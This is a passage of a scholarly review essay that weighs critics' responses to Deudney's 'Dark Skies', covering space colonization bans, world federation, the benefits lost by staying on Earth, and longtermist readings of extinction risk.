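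According to Crawford, Deudney dismisses such a federation (p. 352) by comparing it to failed attempts to federate the British Empire. Crawford finds the comparison forced, since a world federation could grow up alongside the colonies. He is also puzzled that Deudney so often uses "hierarchical world government" as if it meant a totalitarian one, when Deudney elsewhere supports a republican world government with checks on its power. Deudney commented on a draft of the review, but the only correction Crawford records is about how long the delay should last.

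Crawford argues that a world government will need to concentrate some power to deal with dangers on Earth, so the risk of tyranny exists with or without colonies. Deudney had a partial answer in 2016. He said that problems such as climate change come mostly from the unintended effects of what everyone does, and do not push people to form a single state as a hostile group would. This is reasonable for climate change but less convincing for engineered germs, because a government that had to stop anyone from making them would need a great deal of power over its citizens.

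Crawford compares the solar system with the America of 1787, when a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks. Crawford borrows the measure from Deudney, who calls it "effective distance". The comparison is a good one for lawmaking, because a representative on Mars could follow a debate on Earth and vote the same day.

It is a poor comparison for enforcing them. In the eighteenth century, soldiers and letters travelled at similar speeds. When farmers in western Pennsylvania rebelled against a tax in 1794, President Washington had about 13,000 militiamen on the march within three months. With present rockets, a journey to Mars usually takes at least six months, and the planets are well placed for it only about every 26 months. Crawford says Hawaii might as well be a colony on Mars as far as American federal institutions are concerned, but the US Navy can reach Hawaii from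 California in days.

Crawford admits that the Civil War is one significant exception to the American record of peace between the states. The Union won that war by sending armies into the states that had seceded, which is what a federation would find hardest to do on Mars. Settlers who could move asteroids would also be far more dangerous than the Confederacy was.

Loyalty might also be a problem. Crawford cites the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who observed that Americans felt they were one people before they had a common government. Crawford hopes that seeing the Earth from space will give humanity a similar feeling, but people born on Mars may not share it. He claims only that a federation would reduce the risk, not that it would never fail. Bowen also expects people to try to govern the solar system once it becomes feasible, but he sees "no iron law" about what form that government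 will take.

### Agreeing on a ban and enforcing it

According to Mattera, Deudney expects cooperation near the Earth because orbital space is hard to divide, small in practical terms and easily fouled by debris, so every state gains from rules that keep it usable. States do not always act on that interest. Perkovich describes how Russia destroyed one of its own disused satellites in a weapons test in late 2021, leaving at least 1,500 pieces of debris that will endanger spacecraft for years.

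The Law & Liberty reviewer thinks a ban on colonies would be easy to monitor, because the equipment would be too big to hide, but that responding to a violation would be hard. A great power might break the agreement to gain a lasting economic or military advantage, or for the prestige of founding the first colony on Mars. The reviewer asks what other countries would be willing to do if the offender were the United States or China, and suspects that reducing the risks may be the best anyone can do. McKenna has the same worry about asteroid deflection. States could promise never to develop the technology alone, but the promise would not stop them from doing so. He also finds it hard to see how states could ban the testing of new weapons while developing a deflection system that could itself become one.

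Perkovich calls Deudney's goal of scrapping nuclear ballistic missiles laudable but says Deudney ignores the growing number of missiles designed to carry conventional warheads. A country that kept these might be able to fit nuclear warheads to some of them, so a ban would have to cover conventional missiles too or rely on very intrusive inspections. McKenna sees little sign that the nuclear powers want to disarm, and cites an estimate that the United States will spend $1.7 trillion on modernizing its nuclear weapons over three decades.

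Deudney hopes that joint projects in space, such as the International Space Station, can ease rivalries on Earth. Bowen thinks Deudney has cause and effect reversed. American and Soviet crews met in orbit during the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975 because relations had already improved. The United States and China worked together in space after Nixon met Mao, and stopped after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. If Bowen is right, the great powers will form Deudney's asteroid consortium only once they trust one another, and by then they will need it less to keep the peace.

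Crawford doubts that any argument can prevent space settlement, because governments and companies are already pushing so hard for it. He would rather prepare institutions than try "to hold back the tide". Deudney disagrees, arguing that colonizing space is too hard and too risky to be realistically called inevitable (p. 381). He was less sure in 2016, when he said that expansion "may indeed be inevitable". Milligan finds the later claim unpersuasive. He points out that nuclear weapons are also immensely dangerous, yet he cannot imagine how people might have given them up. He argues that even if the risks of space expansion were ten times greater, that would not make up for the lack of a political route to a ban.

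Milligan is right that danger alone doesn't stop people, but difficulty might. Nuclear weapons gave their owners an immediate military advantage, while a colony on Mars would cost a fortune for decades before it gave anyone much power. By accepting a ban, states would also be giving up something none of them yet has, as they have done before. McKenna reports that Deudney thinks the superpowers agreed in 1967 not to claim the Moon because neither knew which would get there first, and each preferred no claims to coming second (p. 244). That suggests a ban may be possible, but only until a country is confident of winning. It is not encouraging that, as Crawford notes, few states have joined the Moon Agreement of 1979, which was meant to build on the 1967 treaty.

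Crawford admits that his plan currently looks utopian. It also requires the federation to be ready before the colonies are strong enough to refuse to join. A world government that could govern Mars could presumably also stop people from going there. Without such a government, nobody could enforce Deudney's ban, and Crawford's settlers would arrive in the anarchy that both men fear.

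## Philosophers and catastrophic-risk writers to 2026: lost benefits, prediction and later use

A ban on space settlement might work and still be a mistake if humanity lost too much by staying on Earth. Crawford thinks Deudney largely ignores this loss. Crawford expects expansion into the solar system to enrich science, philosophy and culture, and he asks whether a future spent entirely on Earth would be richer than one that includes the universe around it.

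### What staying home would cost

Crawford gives his fuller case in *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015). The political scientist Francis Fukuyama predicted that culture would stagnate at the "end of history", when no large political questions remain to fight over, and Crawford sees interstellar exploration as a way to avoid this. His argument does little to weaken Deudney's, because people may need several centuries to build a starship anyway. Crawford's *Widening Perspectives* (2019) describes nearer benefits from studying the history of the universe and the possibility of life elsewhere. Most of that research is done with telescopes and robotic probes, and Deudney wants more of it.

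Crawford also says that Deudney's hope that pictures of the whole Earth will unite people may "partly subvert" the case against settlement, because it implies that going into space can make politics easier. But the pictures don't require settlers, since the uncrewed Voyager 1 took the famous image of the Earth as a pale dot in 1990.

Milligan points to a more practical benefit, planetary science. He calls it the most compelling argument for space expansion, because humanity has to cope with climate change and cannot yet reverse it. He thinks research on polar ice on the Moon and Mars, on ocean worlds and on other atmospheres could help people understand what is happening to the Earth. His main example is the greenhouse effect, which he says scientists recognized on Earth because they had already found it on Venus. He also mentions James Lovelock, who studied Mars and Venus before developing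 his Gaia theory about the Earth.

Milligan reverses the history of the greenhouse effect. John Tyndall measured how carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb heat in 1859, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated how much extra carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. No spacecraft sent back data from Venus until 1962. Scientists did later learn from Venus how extreme the effect can become, and Lovelock's work is a good example of what planetary science can contribute. But researchers learned these things with telescopes, laboratory instruments and robotic probes, all of which Deudney would keep.

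Milligan replies that strong science needs strong infrastructure, so Deudney's plan would produce weaker science. He has a point about cost, because scientists can benefit from money that other people spend for other reasons. NASA's Europa Clipper, a probe to one of Jupiter's icy moons, launched in 2024 on a rocket made by SpaceX, whose stated goal is to settle Mars. That doesn't mean scientists need settlements, and Milligan admits that some of the new infrastructure would be military. Timing is also a problem, because governments will make their most important decisions about the climate within decades, long before anyone could build large settlements.

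He also hopes that people who can bring metals back from asteroids could use the same technology to get rid of nuclear waste and captured carbon dioxide. This is not realistic for carbon dioxide, because humanity emits about 40 billion tonnes a year, and removing that much would take more than a million launches a day with rockets carrying 100 tonnes each.

Charles T. Rubin, who reviewed *Dark Skies* for The New Atlantis in spring 2021, cares less about usefulness. One of his college professors had classed the space programme as "noble and beautiful", a Greek idea that covers things people do beyond what even a good life requires. In *The Case Against the Case Against Space*, Rubin argues that exploration keeps courage, ingenuity and cooperation alive outside markets and war. He wants heroes and thinks heroism requires danger, and he would even see something noble in a death on Mars like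 that of Titus Oates, who walked out of his tent into an Antarctic blizzard in 1912. Each of Deudney's arguments seems strong to him, but he thinks that together they amount to so much caution that almost anything people do, or fail to do, becomes unacceptable.

More satellites would not replace what Rubin values, and Deudney's preference for robots would sacrifice some of it. But people can explore a place without settling it. Antarctica had heroic explorers but still has no self-supporting colony, and under a 1959 treaty it has scientists but no military bases. Oates also chose his own death, unlike people who die because somebody else wanted an adventure. Rubin accepts that "the story changes for species-level risks", though perhaps less than some might think.

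### Weighing the benefits against extinction

Whether benefits like these could outweigh a real risk of extinction depends on how long humanity's future could be and on whether the delay would ever end. Suppose that staying on Earth reduces whatever people value by 10% in each century, and that the delay lasts three centuries. The total loss would equal 0.3 of a century's value, whereas an early extinction would eliminate the value of every century that humanity would otherwise have had.

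Let *b* be the share of value lost in each century of delay, *D* the length of the delay in centuries, and *T* the number of centuries humanity could still expect. Let *r* be the extra risk of early extinction from going now instead of waiting, after subtracting any protection that settlements provide. Going now is better only if

*b* × *D* > *r* × *T*

With the figures above, someone looking a thousand years ahead could accept up to 3% of extra risk, while someone looking a million years ahead could accept only 0.003%.

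If waiting turns into never going, the loss continues through all *T* centuries, and going now is better whenever *b* is larger than *r*. Crawford's worry that humanity might miss a narrow window therefore matters more than the benefits he lists. If Deudney's delay is only a delay, it mostly postpones those benefits, and even a small risk of extinction outweighs them for anyone who cares about the distant future.

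### How far ahead policy can look

Rubin asks how far ahead policymakers should try to look. He thinks it silly to plan around the death of the Sun in billions of years. Planning for the next 10,000 years seems hubristic to him, because civilization is only about that old and few societies or belief systems have lasted even 1,000. He tries 500 years, then 250, then 10, and doesn't settle on a number. Deudney gives no date for a war between Earth and Mars. English colonists in America took about 150 years to rebel, and Rubin thinks Martians could easily take two or three times as long, which would leave 300 to 450 years to prepare. This is reassuring only if people can still change course after founding the colonies, which Deudney thinks would be very hard.

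Rubin also doubts the forecast, because he finds Deudney's model of politics "rather deterministic and materialistic". He says Deudney could have warned space advocates that their project will go badly unless they take the old problems of politics seriously, but instead treats the outcome as so nearly certain that people should start giving things up today. "Deterministic" is too strong, since Deudney writes only that expansion is "likely" to end in war, oppression and extinction (p. 265), and it would be pointless to urge restraint on people who had no choice. But Deudney hardly allows that settlers might find a way to live together under law, even though he thinks rival states might agree to give up their missiles and their plans for Mars.

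Rubin then imagines a European intellectual of around 1700 who correctly predicts that settling the New World will bring ecological destruction, the deaths of most of the indigenous people, terrible wars between colonial powers and the eventual collapse of Europe's old regimes. The intellectual urges governments to limit contact and agree on a common policy of restraint. Rubin says that if Europe had taken this advice, people in the resulting world would be just as complacent about it today as we are about ours, and he doubts that Deudney can help anyone decide which world is better. Descendants in space might find Deudney's fears quaint, but they could hardly thank him for advice that would have prevented them from being born.

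Because the adviser gets everything right, the story doesn't test whether anyone can make such forecasts. It is about who judges the result. People adjust to the world they inherit, but many of the indigenous Americans who died left no descendants to do so, and they would have had good reason to side with the adviser. An extinction would leave nobody to look back on it complacently. The point about birth also applies to almost any large policy, including action on climate change, because such policies affect which people are born later. Few people conclude from this that no policy can be better or worse for the future.

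McCluskey finds the actual history of Britain and its North American colonies comforting. He counts about 11 years of war in four centuries between Britain and the colonists or their descendants, which he considers peaceful by the usual standards of neighbouring countries. His count leaves out the wars that Britain fought against other empires over colonies, such as the Seven Years' War. Infrequent war is also reassuring only if people can survive each one. McCluskey is less comfortable with the example of prehistoric migration out of Africa. The people who left grew apart from those who stayed, and their descendants became strong enough to dominate central Africa. He says he understands why Deudney finds that worrying.

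### Space as a normal or a special domain

Milligan doubts that anyone can make such a forecast, and he explains why by distinguishing two ways of thinking about space. Some people treat it as a "normal domain" and expect familiar ethical and political problems, which call for caution but no unusual alarm. Others treat it as a "special domain" and expect it to lead to utopia or disaster. Some optimists, for example, believe that seeing the Earth from orbit changes people so deeply that it could transform politics. Milligan considers Deudney by far the most rigorous of the pessimists, but he sympathizes with Brian Patrick Green, whose textbook *Space Ethics* (2022) he reviews alongside *Dark Skies*. Green thinks space makes the problem of dangerous technology more complex, but not different in kind.

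Milligan does not claim to have refuted Deudney. He thinks too many things, including politics and other new technologies, could change the outcome for anyone to be sure where expansion is heading. This is a sensible reason for doubt, but the label "special" doesn't count against Deudney, because his premises are ordinary. Deudney expects ordinary rivalry with far more powerful weapons, so a critic has to show that either the rivalry or the weapons will be less dangerous than he supposes.

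Milligan also grants that uncertainty may help Deudney. If nobody knows where expansion leads, the possible harm could still outweigh the hopes. A precautionary principle, under which people should avoid a possible grave harm without waiting for proof, might then support Deudney's recommendation. Milligan replies that staying on Earth is dangerous too, chiefly because of climate change. He is right that precaution gives little guidance when either choice could end badly, but his example is weak because most of the climate research he wants does not depend on settlement.

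Rubin gives a better example, asking whether giving up large structures in space will still seem wise if one day only a structure that cools the Earth can stop global warming. Even here there is an alternative, since aircraft could spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere much sooner and far more cheaply. The refuge argument is probably the best way to use precaution against Deudney.

### Longtermist readers

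When Fenwick published his summary of *Dark Skies* in December 2022, he had seen few longtermists discuss it, although a book about extinction should interest people who consider improving the very long-term future a key moral priority. He recommends it to them and thinks it contains more ideas than nine books in ten. He also thinks it could have been half as long, and that Deudney criticizes other people's ideas much harder than his own.

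Fenwick is least convinced when Deudney treats humans changing into other species as comparable to extinction. He says Deudney hardly considers that such descendants might have lives well worth living. Deudney also says little about digital people (minds that run on computers), although many longtermists expect them to do most of the settling. He does not take seriously the "astronomical waste" argument that humanity would lose an immense amount of good life by failing to use the resources of space.

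That argument helps Deudney more than Fenwick suggests. Bostrom, who made it in 2003, concluded that safety matters far more than speed, and that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The inequality above gives ten million years if the future lasts a billion years and each century of delay loses all of that century's value. A longtermist who believed Deudney about the risk should therefore accept a few centuries of delay. Fenwick's point about descendants is harder to answer.

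The question of who counts as a survivor comes up again in Deudney's explanation of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations among so many stars. He suggests that other civilizations either spread into space and destroyed themselves or saw the danger and stayed at home. Fenwick objects that the winners of a war would still exist. This is also a problem for Deudney's forecast about humanity, because a war between worlds that one side wins would be a catastrophe but would end the human species only if none of the survivors were human.

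Fenwick also asks what would keep people on Earth. Deudney warns that space advocates have such grand aims that they might feel justified in using any means. Fenwick points out that a government trying to prevent extinction could justify extreme oppression in the same way. Deudney prefers mutual restraint between states, which offers some protection, but he would still need to say how much force states could use against people determined to leave.

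McCluskey, who reviewed the book in December 2023, counts himself among Deudney's adversaries. He says 95% of it is uncontroversial claims that accurately describe the views Deudney attacks. His main complaint is that Deudney gives little support for the prediction that his own policies would turn out better. McCluskey has less faith than Deudney in arms control and more in wealth, which he thinks makes people less willing to take risks. He expects the technologies Deudney opposes to make people richer and longer-lived, and so less warlike.

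The complaint is fair. Treaties have limited some nuclear arsenals for a few decades, but that is weak evidence that every spacefaring state would keep a much broader agreement for centuries. McCluskey's own case has a similar weakness, since a general decline in war deaths is weak evidence about the rare, enormous wars that Deudney fears. McCluskey thinks the evidence on the whole goes against Deudney, but he is "uneasy" that he cannot say anything stronger.

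McCluskey answers some of Deudney's comparisons more convincingly. Deudney predicts that settlements will be unfree partly because ships are never democracies, and McCluskey replies that eighteenth-century pirate ships were. Pirates, however, could desert at the next port and breathe the air there, which space settlers could not count on. On the failed federation of the British Empire, McCluskey observes that anarchy among Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand has hardly been frightening. They stayed at peace without a federal government, although they shared a monarch and long relied on the same navy.

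McCluskey concedes that space settlement is not urgent. He used to assume that land and natural resources largely determine how rich a society is, but he now cites 2014 figures showing that natural resources made up about half of poor countries' wealth and only 3% of rich countries' wealth. He expects large-scale settlement to begin in a few decades, which is still much earlier than Deudney wants.

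### Later citations

In a 2022 chapter, Crawford relied heavily on *Dark Skies* and accepted its warning about anarchy between worlds. Skran mentioned the book only in passing in 2023, as a contrast to *Astrotopia*.

Ćirković (2026) draws on Milligan's reply to Deudney without naming Deudney. In *We the Living*, he uses Milligan's distinction between normal and special domains to defend space advocates who say "we" when they mean the whole human species. He says that most advocates see space as a normal domain, a natural extension of the atmosphere, and that sceptics who think it special have to prove it. But Milligan said that utopian advocates also see space as special. Ćirković seems to see it that way too, since he calls settlement the greatest cultural shift in about four billion years of life on Earth.

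Ćirković responds to writers who ask which part of humanity space settlement would save or benefit by arguing that people who will never dance with the Bolshoi Ballet still gain from its existence. This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks only the settlers would benefit, but it doesn't answer Deudney, whom Ćirković never mentions. Deudney also writes about humanity as a whole, and he objects that settlement could end it.
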